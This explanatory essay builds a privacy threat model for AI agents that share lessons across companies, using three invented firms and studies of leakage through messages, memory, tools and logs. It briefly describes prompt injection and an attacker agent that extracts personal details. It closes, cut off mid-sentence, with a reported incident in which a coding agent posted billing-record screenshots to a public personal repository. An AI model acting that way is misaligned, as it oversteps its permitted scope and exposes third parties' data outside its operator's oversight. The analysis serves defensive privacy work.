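# A Privacy Threat Model for Knowledge Exchange Between AI Instances

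## What AI instances exchange, and what a threat model must state

A privacy threat model for knowledge exchange between AI instances lists who takes part in the exchange or can watch it, what each of them sees, and what they must not be able to work out from it. Such a model is needed because the AI systems that companies run to write code, answer customers or search archives have recently begun to pass on what they learn. A coding assistant that fixes a bug can share the fix with another company's assistant, and the fix may hint at the first company's plans, customers or weak points.

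An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, with its own context (the text it is working from), memory and permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more narrowly, as a context window together with the user who opened it, or roughly one chat session. Two instances can run on the same underlying model and still hold different knowledge. The paper treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or act on something they share, such as one user's bank account. Knowledge therefore passes from one company's assistant to another's only through links of these kinds, and a threat model examines those links. An instance's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it, and its *user* is the person it acts for.

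Most AI instances that exchange knowledge are agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes an agent as a language model that works in a loop, choosing a step towards its goal, taking it, and using the result to choose the next step until the task is finished. Along the way it reads databases, calls tools and writes notes to itself, so it usually holds far more information than it needs for any one message.

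### How instances share what they know

The simplest form of exchange is a direct message from one instance to another. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one set of rules for such messages. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists privacy as a benefit, because agents can work together without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools. This benefit is limited, because the message itself still leaves the company.

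Instances can also read and write a shared memory. This is useful because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents without one must send everything directly and lose whatever scrolls out of their context. It also changes who can see the information. The sender of a message chooses its recipient, but an entry in a shared memory can be read by whoever queries it later, which may include an instance started after the entry was written.

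A third form is the distilled lesson or skill, where an instance passes on only the reusable part of an experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory design in which each user has a separate instance. ShareMem puts general procedures into a common pool and leaves personal preferences in each user's own store. For example, it might share a coding procedure that suits every employee of a firm, but not a naming convention that suits only the contributor. The three forms overlap in practice because lessons travel by message or through a shared memory.

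Operators want these exchanges because their agents keep solving the same problems. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a beta exchange for coding agents in June. It gave the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. The example is a vendor's illustration, but Hu and colleagues measured gains from pooled experience. An agent searches the exchange first. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. One type of post, "Today I Learned", records what broke, what the agent tried, what worked and why, which gives a privacy analyst much more to consider than the fix itself.

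Accounts differ on how a post is checked before it goes out. Stack Overflow says the agent's instruction file tells it to show the draft to its human owner. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that publication requires human approval. A threat model should state whether the system blocks publication until a human approves or only instructs the agent to ask, because an agent might skip an instruction.

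Mozilla.ai has a similar project, cq. Its March draft design, in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), has three tiers. An agent's own notes stay local. An organisation's agents share a private store for lessons such as the right timeout for the company's database. A public commons holds facts anyone can use, such as a missing function in one release of a graphics library. At the launch announced in *cq exchange*, only Mozilla.ai could add to the commons, and separate spaces for organisations were still to come. Exchange between companies that keep secrets from each other is thus at an early stage, which is a good time to write down what it must not reveal.

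### Three companies and one library

Suppose that companies A, B and C all use the same open-source library to connect their software to databases, and that their coding assistants exchange lessons about it. The companies are invented. Their assistants know, want and hide different things:

| Company | What its assistant has learned | What it would gain | What the company wants to keep to itself |
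|---|---|---|---|
| A, a payroll firm | Version 4 drops connections above 50,000 simultaneous users; a longer timeout cures it | Ways to log access to sensitive records | It is testing at that scale because it plans to buy a rival |
| B, an online shop | Workarounds for the quirks of version 3 | A list of what breaks in the move to version 4 | It still runs version 3, which has a published security hole |
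| C, a software contractor | A way to log every person who opens a record | A's cure for the dropped connections | Its client is a hospital, and the contract forbids C to say so |

Each assistant also holds passwords and access keys for its own company's systems, and no lesson about the library needs to include them. The hospital is a *third party*, meaning that the exchange can expose it even though it takes no part and has no say in the rules.

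### What a threat model states

In security work a threat model sets out which adversaries a system must withstand and what those adversaries can do. For privacy in an exchange, it is a set of statements of one form: *this observer, seeing this, must not learn that about this party*. Three of them for the example might read:

- B's assistant, seeing A's lessons and the times at which they arrive, must not learn that A plans to buy a rival.
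- The assistants of A and C, putting together everything B has asked either of them, must not learn that B still runs version 3.
- The firm that hosts the shared memory, seeing every entry and every query, must not learn that the hospital is C's client.

The statement is not testable if any part is missing. For example, "A's plans must stay private" does not specify an observer, so nobody can say whether a given message violates it.

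The form has an exact counterpart in He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, who work with shopping and messaging agents. They call everything that reaches an observer its *view*, and they start from the principle that an observer learns a fact only if its view changes when the fact changes. So take two worlds that agree on everything the task needs and differ only in the private fact. In one, A plans to buy a rival; in the other it does not. Agents behave with some randomness, so each world produces a probability distribution over the views that B's assistant might receive. Call the two distributions P₀ and P₁. The requirement is

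TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε

for every observer that may not learn the fact. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and ε is the *privacy budget*, the amount of difference that the designers will tolerate. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, the best possible observer guesses the true one with probability ½(1 + TV). At a distance of 0 it may as well toss a coin. At 0.2 it is right 60 per cent of the time.

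He and colleagues also show that part of the disclosure can be unavoidable. Write S for the private fact, C for what the task needs and V for the view. If the observer has to learn C for the task to work, then

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Better design can shrink the second term. The first is a floor that no agent which completes the task can get under.

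That floor applies to Company B. It wants to know what breaks in the move from version 3 to version 4, and asking about that move more or less reveals its current version. B can fetch the upgrade notes for every version, so that the request no longer depends on the one it runs, or it can hide who is asking, or it can accept that the peer who answers will know. It cannot put the question to A under its own name and also demand that A learn nothing about its version. Writing the statement down exposes this conflict before anyone builds anything.

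### Why permission does not settle it

The obvious protection is access control, or rules on who may read what. Lahjouji and Colaco call it the primary control because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. In their comparison of protections, however, they rate it as ineffective against inference and against *compositional leakage*, in which answers that are harmless one by one disclose a fact in combination. The ratings are two researchers' reading of a scattered literature with many provisional results, but the reasoning behind this one seems sound, since access control decides whether B's question may go to A and doesn't limit what A concludes from it.

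Other recent threat models make the same distinction. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) assumes that a sound policy governs which fields a sender may release, and that an attacker who knows the policy still tries to infer the sender's private state from the transcript. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) makes the related point that ordinary, task-directed messages may reveal a private state to a monitor that only watches.

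He and colleagues gave a shopping agent, built on the language model Qwen3-8B, requests mixed with personal background that the purchase did not require, and let the store's AI assistant ask about the customer. A larger model then received the merchant's view and two candidate sets of private facts, and had to pick the true set. It was right about 78 per cent of the time. A separate judge model checked each conversation for any mention of a protected fact. Even where the judge found none, the larger model was right roughly 61 per cent of the time, which is better than chance. Instructing the agent to protect privacy lowered neither figure. The agent had replaced the facts with vaguer phrases. When one user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

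This result may not carry over to coding assistants. The shop was a simulation, and the two candidate sets differed in every private detail, which gave the observer several clues at once. Single messages leaked little in the same study, and a short lesson about a library may be closer to a single message than to a long conversation. But exchanges of lessons rely on replacing specific facts with general ones for protection, and in the simulation the general facts still pointed to the specific ones. In Wilson's draft, a financial firm's agents find that an internal risk-scoring service needs 15 seconds during batch runs, while the documentation gives 5. Before the lesson goes public, the agent removes the service's name and turns the finding into advice about internal services in general. That may well be enough for this lesson. But the same treatment would leave the figure of 50,000 users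 in A's lesson, and a peer who knows that A has 10,000 customers would wonder why the figure is so much higher.

### Describing the adversary

The word "attacker" doesn't describe the observers in these statements precisely enough. Lahjouji and Colaco classify an adversary by *intent*, *position* and *observation*. Its intent is either curious or malicious. A curious adversary, which cryptographers call honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol and infers whatever it can, while a malicious one actively tries to extract data. Its position may be that of an outsider who deals with the agent only through its inputs and outputs, an insider with more access than it needs, another agent, or a tool or service that the agent calls. It observes either the final answer alone or also the steps behind it, such as queries, retrieved results, memory writes and messages between agents.

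The second axis should list the infrastructure that carries the exchange separately. *CAPED* (2026), a defence for assistants that operate a phone's screen, considers a remote model that receives screenshots and returns correct actions, but whose provider may also keep the screenshots and use them for something else. The host of a memory shared by A, B and C would be in the same position and could see data from all three.

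Two more axes matter for an exchange of knowledge, though the survey treats them as kinds of leakage rather than traits of the adversary. One is whether an observer works alone or pools information with others. *LCGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that share internal model states instead of text, distinguishes an adversary who sees one link from one who sees many, and warns that information that can't be recovered from a single transmission may be recoverable from several. The other is time, since a year of questions from B may let A determine B's version even if a single question barely changes A's guess.

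Separating position from intent reveals an adversary that a list of attackers easily misses. The survey's own list of positions includes a *compromised* peer, but an uncompromised peer that is entitled to take part in the exchange and breaks no rule appears only when one combines the position "peer" with the intent "curious". This is also the adversary to expect most often between companies that trade lessons in good faith.

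Lahjouji and Colaco separate one more pair of things, which they find that the literature often runs together: the *outcome*, or what kind of disclosure occurs, and the *vector*, or how somebody triggers it. They count six outcomes:

- direct disclosure in an answer
- leakage from intermediate steps
- leakage of structure and metadata, such as the names of a database's tables
- inference
- compositional leakage
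- breaches of policy or consent

They count four vectors. One is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. The others are false entries planted in the agent's memory, excessive permissions and a compromised peer.

B's secret shows why the distinction matters. An attacker could plant an instruction in a lesson that makes B's assistant report its configuration, revealing version 3. B's assistant could also reveal version 3 without any attack, by asking its honest question about the upgrade. A perfect defence against prompt injection would prevent only the first disclosure. The survey finds no primary vector for leakage of structure and metadata, which arises chiefly from the agent's own queries and error messages. A threat model that lists only vectors will therefore miss disclosures that don't need one. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since "inference"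 describes how an observer learns a fact as much as what the fact is.

### The order of work

The form of the statements suggests an order for building the model. The analyst first maps every channel and recipient to establish the views, because judging what an observer might infer requires knowing what it receives. The protected interests come next. Three need particular care: credentials, because one leaked key opens a whole system; the pattern of who works with whom; and the fact that an instance knows a particular thing. A filter that looks for names and personal data can miss the last two entirely. The analyst can then consider the adversaries in order of reach, from a single trusted peer, to several peers that pool what they hold, to an observer that returns repeatedly. Choosing and testing protections comes last, because a protection can only be judged against a particular statement.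 Any disclosure that remains possible is the *residual risk*, and the operators have to decide whether to accept it.

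## Mapping the channels and the recipients

To map an exchange, an analyst lists every channel by which information leaves an instance, every party that can read each channel, and every party those readers can pass the information to. Each new party has its own channels, so the analyst repeats these steps until no new parties appear. The finished map covers everywhere a fact could travel, including places nobody meant to send it.

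### Seven channels

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tracked private data through systems in which several agents share a task. They distinguish seven channels, which look like this for Company A's assistant:

| Channel | What it carries | Who can read it | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | A summary of the fix | A's engineer | E-mail, a public bug report |
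| Messages between agents | The lesson about dropped connections | The assistants of B and C | Any agent to which B or C hands work |
| Tool arguments | A web search for "timeout 50,000 users" | The search provider | The provider's own suppliers |
| Tool results | A load-test report from a cloud service | A's assistant and the cloud service | Whatever the assistant writes next |
| Shared memory | The stored lesson | B, C and the memory's host | Instances that start later, the host's backups |
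| Visible logs | The steps behind the fix, including why A ran the test | A's staff and the firm that monitors A's logs | That firm's support staff and tools |
| Artifacts | A settings file with a comment about the test | Anyone with access to A's code | Contractors who copy the code |

The benchmark treats messages and shared memory as internal channels because all its agents work for one organisation. Between A, B and C, however, they are the channels that cross company boundaries.

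El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, of which the task needed three. They ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Each scenario ran once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that handed work to a second agent. They counted any field the task did not need as a leak, wherever it appeared.

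Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2 per cent of runs to 27.2 per cent. But the messages between the agents leaked in 68.8 per cent of runs and the shared memory in 46.7 per cent. In 41.7 per cent of runs, a message or memory entry contained private data but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs misses, but it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 60 per cent of the runs that leaked anywhere.

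Messages leaked even without an attacker, in 69.3 per cent of runs, compared with 66.3 per cent of runs with the strongest attacker. The absolute rate is less certain, because a smaller test of four agent frameworks in the same study, also without attackers, found only 28 to 35 per cent. The definition of a leak is also strict, counting needless sharing between two agents of the same hospital even if no outsider sees the data. This suits an exchange between companies, where the other agent is an outsider. But agents that work for the same employer have less reason to hold back, so the rates between companies could be lower.

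The large runs measured only the final output, messages and memory. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put private data into tool arguments in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, and into logs even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data appeared in tool arguments in 74 per cent of cases and in logs in 85 per cent. The log figure was higher because the agent sometimes reasoned about private data in its log and then kept it out of the tool call. Company A's log-monitoring firm therefore belongs on the map, although nobody at A would think of it as part of the exchange.

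### The recipient nobody had listed

Mapping the channels shows what leaves A. To find out where it goes next, A has to know something about its peers, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* does not require agents to show each other their memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a peer sees an agent card, a task number and the states that the task passes through. The card is a structured file that gives the agent's identity, capabilities, address and authentication requirements.

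The card also discloses information, so it needs its own row on the map. If C's card advertised "access logging for patient records", readers could guess that C has a hospital client before C's assistant sent any messages.

Because the agents' internals are hidden from each other, B's assistant can't read A's memory, but A also can't see which other agents B's assistant uses. A can require B not to pass a lesson on, but it can't watch whether B complies. It has to ask B's operator, or rely on a contract or on a control that runs on B's side.

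Suppose A does ask. B replies that its assistant hands upgrade tests to an agent run by an outside testing firm, along with any lessons that seem relevant. B had not listed the firm because it considered the testing agent one of its own tools. The firm also works for the rival that A plans to buy. It knows that the rival has 40,000 customers and A has 10,000, and A's lesson mentions a fault at 50,000 users, the combined total. B was allowed to read the lesson, and its assistant forwarded it in the ordinary course of its work, so the lesson reached the firm without any attack.

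### How often added agents receive the secret

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured this kind of forwarding. They ran 485 AgentLeak scenarios that involve real coordination between agents in three kinds of topology: a coordinator with workers, peers that can all message each other, and a hierarchy with two sub-coordinators under a root agent. They varied only the number and arrangement of agents, keeping the task, the secret and the permissions the same. The added agents had no permission to receive the secret. The main runs used the model Qwen3-32B and the framework LangGraph, which is software that passes work between agents.

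The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure on any channel, which they call *surface leakage*, hardly moved. It stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent. The share in which the secret reached an added agent changed a great deal, even without an attacker:

| Topology | Agents | Secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and workers | 7 | 35.3% |
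| Peers | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peers | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peers | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

Under the strongest adversary, the figure for the hierarchy was 52.2 per cent, the highest in the main runs. The headline rise from 0 to 52.2 per cent is partly definitional, since a system of two agents has no added agents to leak to. The experiment does show that ordinary coordination passed the secret to added agents in a third to a half of scenarios, while a count of disclosures would have barely changed. Ten peers were also no worse than four, so the number of agents is a poor substitute for a map of channels and recipients.

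Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the secret reached some unauthorised recipient, old or new, in 84 to 86 per cent of scenarios. By their definitions, every such case should also count as surface leakage, but they report a much lower rate of surface leakage. The comparison between topologies is therefore safer to use than the absolute levels.

They also sorted the conversations by type of turn. When one agent asked another to confirm or deny a particular value, the reply disclosed the secret 25.9 per cent of the time. No other type of turn had a disclosure rate above 3 per cent. So a question like "Are you still on version 3?" is riskier for B to receive than a general request for advice.

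Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, studied an agent that actively tries to extract personal details from another agent. Their test, MAMA, places a document containing these details in one agent's memory and makes another agent the attacker. Four to six agents then work on a harmless question for up to ten rounds. The model often refused open instructions to steal the details, so the attacker's instructions presented asking for them as necessary for the task. The attacker recovered more when the network had more connections, when the attacker was closer to the target, and when the target was more central. Most leaks occurred in the first few rounds. Locations and times leaked more readily than identity credentials.

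Liu and colleagues found chains and trees to be the safest of their six topologies, but the hierarchy, which is a kind of tree, did worst in Ogundoyin and Ikram's main runs. The studies examined different questions. An attacker in a tree may be several steps from its target, which makes extraction harder, but a tree also has intermediaries whose job is to pass work along. Ogundoyin and Ikram's forwarding result matters more for A, B and C, because the testing firm never asked for A's secret.

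### Frameworks and models change the map

The ranking of topologies also depends on the software. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated their runs in the AutoGen framework, the secret reached an added agent in 24.7 per cent of hierarchy scenarios, compared with 37.5 per cent of peer scenarios.

The difference was traced to the paths that messages took. When the secret could reach an added agent only through an intermediary, it did so in 2.8 per cent of runs in AutoGen and 60.3 per cent in LangGraph. A likely reason is that AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact in each new message to pass it on, while LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. The traces fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, a diagram of who messages whom is misleading for a system with shared state, because an agent that looks three steps away may be only one step away.

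A separate comparison ran the same 485 scenarios through eight frameworks. Excluding authorised disclosures, leakage ranged from 0.29 per cent in Google's ADK to 43.38 per cent in AutoGen, about 150 times as high. Four frameworks were above 20 per cent and four were below 1 per cent, with differences inside the low group too small to mean much. A low rate may reflect inaccuracy rather than better protection. LlamaIndex leaked rarely, but it also reproduced only 36 per cent of the checkable values correctly, so some secrets may have stayed safe because the agents garbled them.

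Leakage also varies by model. In the topologies with added agents, the secret reached one of them in 57 to 66 per cent of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but only 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini-3.7-Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini never forwarded social security or phone numbers to an added agent, but it forwarded confidential strategy in 27.6 per cent of cases and internal notes in 36.4 per cent. This matters to Company A because a plan to buy a rival is confidential strategy. Company A also doesn't choose B's model or framework, so it can learn little about B's system by testing its own.

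### Leakage along a chain

A's lesson travels through B to the testing firm, and each agent on the way may add its own secrets. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) asked how much the last output in such a chain can reveal about all the secrets added before it.

In their model, agent i receives the previous output, combines it with its own secret Sᵢ and the public inputs, and produces the output Oᵢ. Each output may reveal only a limited amount about that agent's own secret, so I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, where I is again mutual information. Assume also that the secrets are independent of each other and travel only through the outputs. Then for a chain of N agents

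I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

If every agent has the same limit ε, the right-hand side is (2^N − 1)ε. Three agents limited to 0.1 bits each could together reveal up to 0.7 bits, and five could reveal up to 3.1. Adding the limits would give 0.3 and 0.5 bits.

The doubling happens because an output can reveal little about one secret until the reader knows another. For example, an output might show only whether two yes-or-no secrets match. It reveals neither secret by itself, but anyone who knows one can work out the other. The proof shows that at each agent this extra leakage is at most everything the chain has leaked so far. The running total can therefore double at each step, and the agent's own ε is added to that.

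A secret doesn't necessarily grow clearer each time an agent passes it on. Under the same assumptions, the last output can't reveal more about A's secret alone than A's own output did, because the later agents have nothing else to work from. The example breaks those assumptions because A chose its test load to match its own customers and the rival's combined, and the testing firm knows the rival's size from working for it.

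Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions. With LLaMA-7B on the medical questions, average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. These figures measure the local leakage that the theorem takes as given, not what the final output reveals about all the secrets together, although Asif and Mohammadi Amiri read them as support for the theorem. The increase suggests that longer chains can leak more at each step. Adding a penalty on leakage during training cut the averages to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, but lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points.

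The formula gives the first agent's leakage the largest weight. It only sets an upper limit, so this weighting may not hold in actual chains, but it makes intuitive sense because later agents cannot forward what A removes before sending the lesson.

### Marking who may receive what

Once the map shows where a fact can go, the operators mark which of those deliveries they permit. Ogundoyin and Ikram do this with an *authorisation relation*. Its inputs are the protected fact, its type, the channel, the recipient, and whether the recipient was there originally or came in with the larger topology. It returns either "allow" or "sanitise". For example, it might return "allow" for A's load figure in a message to B's assistant and "sanitise" for the same figure in a message to the testing firm's agent. A fact leaks only if the recipient lacks permission and can recover the fact from what arrives.

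The paper's sanitiser, RECONS, applies the relation to each item before it reaches the next agent or tool. It detects facts that may need protection, determines whether the recipient may have them, and transforms those the recipient may not have. It replaces account numbers with encrypted ones in the same format, names with consistent pseudonyms, and sensitive prose with vaguer prose. If none of these works, it deletes the passage. Only messages and memory reads identify a recipient, so on the other channels RECONS uses a rule based on the fact alone.

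The test on 405 scenarios that had played no part in the design gave these results:

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures that got through | Authorised disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Without a sanitiser, 96.7 per cent of unauthorised disclosures got through. RECONS stops about as many as blanket redaction does and removes far less of what the policy allows. The evidence for the second point is thin, because it comes from only 303 authorised disclosures across 10 scenarios. The paper also reports that 0 per cent of authorised disclosures survived with no sanitiser, which is odd, since doing nothing should leave them intact.

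A list of permitted facts that ignored the recipient let through 29.81 per cent of unauthorised disclosures and preserved every authorised one. Checking the recipient as well added about half a percentage point of protection, so most of the gain over blanket redaction comes from having a list at all. Almost nothing was permitted in these scenarios, and the check could matter more between companies that permit more sharing.

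Of the disclosures that got past RECONS, 95.5 per cent were facts it had never detected, so better rules would not have prevented most of them. It most often missed information that is sensitive only in context, letting through 55.7 per cent of it, compared with 23.3 per cent of identifiers with a fixed format. A's figure of 50,000 users has no distinctive format and names nobody, so a detector is unlikely to flag it.

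Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule that sanitised a fact whenever its recipient could pass it on to someone unauthorised. It would have blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures in their development set, since agents never use most of the paths open to them. An automatic filter based on possible paths would therefore block too much, but A can use a map of those paths to see which recipients to ask about. A can ask B to keep the lesson away from the testing firm. It can also leave out the number and write that connections drop under heavy load, although B would then have to find out whether its own traffic is heavy enough to matter.

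## Listing the protected interests

Whether A should leave the load figure out of its lesson depends on what it needs to hide, from whom, and for how long. The operators need a list of *protected interests* to settle such questions in advance. Each entry gives the holder of the interest, the fact to hide, the observers who must not learn it, how long it must stay hidden, and the harm if they learn it.

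For A's plan to buy its rival, the holder is A, and the observers are B, C, the host of the shared memory and the testing firm that works for B. The secret expires when A announces the purchase. If it gets out sooner, the price may rise or another bidder may appear. A can use the holder, the fact and the observers to write a testable statement of the kind described in the first section, and the period and the harm to decide how much protection is justified. A can protect a secret that expires in three months by withholding the lesson until then, but delay can't protect a patient's diagnosis, because it never expires.

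### Four kinds of privacy among software agents

Researchers on cooperating software agents drew up a list like this well before today's AI agents existed. Léauté and Faltings (2014), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, studied agents that must reach a joint decision without pooling their data. Each agent controls some choices, called variables, such as when its owner attends a meeting. Constraints determine which combinations of choices are acceptable, and the agents exchange messages until they find a combination that satisfies every constraint. Two agents are neighbours if they share a constraint. All the agents are honest but curious, like the curious peers in an exchange of lessons.

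Léauté and Faltings define four kinds of privacy:

- *Agent privacy* means that no agent can discover the identity, or even the existence, of an agent that is not its neighbour. Suppose a chief executive is scheduling one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a second company. If the journalist learns that the other executive is involved, the plan to merge the companies may leak.
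- *Topology privacy* means that no agent can discover a variable, a constraint or a loop of constraints unless one of its own variables is part of it. When airlines apply for landing slots, the mere existence of a constraint between an airline and an airport shows that the airline plans to fly there.
- *Constraint privacy* means that no agent can discover what a constraint allows or forbids unless the constraint involves one of its own variables. In meeting scheduling, this protects people's calendars.
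- *Decision privacy* means that no agent can discover the value that another agent's variable takes in the final solution. The people at a meeting have to know when it takes place, but others may have no business knowing.

These are worth checking separately because a protocol can do well on one and fail another. Léauté and Faltings discuss an earlier cryptographic protocol that keeps the content of each agent's constraints secret while the agents compute a solution. But every agent has to know all the variables and their possible values to take part, which breaks agent privacy and topology privacy before the computation starts. Other protocols search for a solution step by step, and their running time depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, so an observer can estimate how full people's calendars are just by timing the search.

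### What the result gives away

The four definitions leave out what Léauté and Faltings call *semi-private information*. This is whatever an agent can deduce about other agents from its initial knowledge of the problem and the values of its own variables in the solution. Their example is a puzzle in which neighbours must have different colours. If the only colours are red and blue, an agent that receives red knows that all its neighbours are blue.

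No protocol can promise to hide what an agent can deduce from its own input and its own answer, because a protocol that withheld the answer would be useless. Suppose a trusted outsider collected all the constraints, solved the puzzle privately and told each agent only its own colour. The agent with red could still work out its neighbours' colours.

The same thing can happen to B. Suppose the three companies agree to pool lessons only about versions of the library that at least two of them run. Their assistants compute which versions qualify using encryption, so no company sees what another runs, and the result is version 3. A runs only version 4, so it can infer from the result that B and C both run version 3. Better encryption would not have prevented this.

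The companies could have asked for a different result. With three colours in the puzzle, the agent with red knows only that each neighbour is blue or green. Similarly, with ten companies in the exchange, A would learn only that at least two of the other nine run version 3. The companies could also pool lessons about every version and skip the computation. When the agreed result would reveal what a holder has an interest in protecting, either the task should change or the holder should consent to the disclosure.

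How much an observer can deduce also depends on what it already knew. Léauté and Faltings assume that agents that are not neighbours initially know nothing about each other. But companies in the same industry know a good deal about each other. The testing firm, for example, knew the size of A's rival. The list should therefore include what each observer probably knows already.

### What the older list lacks

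There is no standard list of protected interests, even for software agents. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) lists domain privacy (which options an agent has at all), constraint privacy, assignment privacy and algorithmic privacy. It has no separate entry for who takes part or how the participants are connected. According to Léauté and Faltings, earlier work had mostly ignored both of these, along with decision privacy.

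Both lists depend on the problem having fixed variables, but AI instances write free text, and nobody can list in advance every fact that a sentence might touch on. Every secret in the older work also belongs to an agent inside the problem, so the lists would not cover the hospital that employs C. Agents in the older work are mostly assumed to know in full every constraint that involves their own variables, so the lists have no entry for *possession*, the fact that an agent knows a particular thing. But A's assistant reveals something just by having a cure for a fault that appears above 50,000 users. Passwords don't fit the lists either, because the harm from a leaked password comes from what it opens.

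The four definitions also don't distinguish serious disclosures from trivial ones, whereas Savaux and colleagues give each disclosure a price. In their example, three students in Paris, Berlin and Brussels want to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Each student has a travel cost for each city and would pay something to keep it private, because it hints at where they live. London is the cheapest, at $230 for all three. The privacy cost is $260 if they propose London straight away, but rises to $320 if they all propose Rome first and then settle on London.

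They travel only once, at the end, but they lose some privacy with every proposal, including the ones they drop. Similarly, in the exchange of lessons, B loses some privacy with every question it asks, whether or not the answer is useful. The values assigned to these losses carry over less well, because adding them up assumes that each disclosure does harm independently of the others. An observer who knows nothing about A can do little harm with its load figure, but one who knows the customer numbers of both companies can infer the takeover from it.

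### Operators and users

Operators have the most obvious interests. A wants to keep its plan secret, and B its weakness. Operators may also want to hide who their suppliers are. If A's lesson quotes an error code that only one cloud service produces, readers learn which service A uses, and an attacker learns which service to study.

The list also needs an entry for an operator's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the operator gives an instance before any user writes to it. Suppose B uses the system prompt to tell its assistant not to propose moving to version 4 until the December sales are over. If the assistant repeats this to explain why it is looking for a temporary workaround, its peers learn that the security hole will stay open until January.

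Users have interests of their own, chiefly in their identity and preferences. Suppose an engineer at B took the shop offline for an hour while trying a workaround. B may be happy to share a lesson that describes what went wrong, but the engineer would rather future employers didn't read it. Removing her name may not hide her identity if B has only two database engineers. Her preferences are harder to put in a single entry because they tend to show over many messages.

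Three more kinds of entry apply to almost every participant. Credentials must stay hidden from everyone who doesn't need them, until the operator replaces them. Topology covers what Léauté and Faltings divide into agent privacy and topology privacy. They protect part of this information by giving variables random codenames. If C's assistant exchanges messages with an assistant at the hospital, that connection alone identifies the client. Possession needs an entry wherever having a piece of knowledge suggests why the participant has it.

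### Third parties

Third parties are the easiest to leave off the list. They didn't agree to the exchange and usually don't know it exists, and the participants don't have to explain a leak to them unless a contract or a law requires it. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, gives an example in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). An agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what was written by friends and family, who never agreed to that.

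An analyst can find the third parties by returning to the map of channels and asking, for each source an assistant reads, whom the information is about and on what terms the operator received it. Company A runs payrolls, so its systems hold the salaries of people who work for other firms. Company B holds information about its shoppers, and Company C about the hospital and its patients. C's logging method also records everyone who opens a file, so attaching a sample log to the lesson would expose the hospital's nurses and doctors.

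The rival that A wants to buy is also a third party, and an awkward case because A is hiding the plan from it.

The operator that holds these people's information is the natural choice to represent them when the operators draw up the list, since it knows the terms on which it received the information. C can ask the hospital whether it minds a general lesson about logging. It can't realistically ask the patients, so by default it should share nothing that came from their records, even in altered form. But if C shares too much, it gets useful lessons in return while the hospital bears much of the harm. The list should therefore name the hospital as the holder of its own entry rather than fold that entry into C's, because C's willingness to risk its own secrets gives it no right to risk the hospital's.

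### Judging a flow by its context

Many of these facts are kept from some people and routinely shared with others. The hospital's patients expect a nurse to read their files. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which somebody gave it. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the kind of information, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which it passes between them (the transmission principle). A doctor who learns of a patient's illness in confidence may tell a specialist for the sake of treatment, but telling the patient's employer the same thing would break the norm.

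Two cases from September 2026 show what this adds to a list of secret facts. In both, an agent passed on information while doing an ordinary task, though neither case involved companies exchanging lessons.

The first comes from *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow. A developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked a coding agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen, and the reviewers needed to see screenshots. The code-hosting site GitHub accepted such images only through a web browser, and coding agents work from a command line. The agent reportedly created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted the screenshots there, which showed a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice because the repository was outside the company's own part of GitHub, and the screenshots were still online when Glow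 got in touch.

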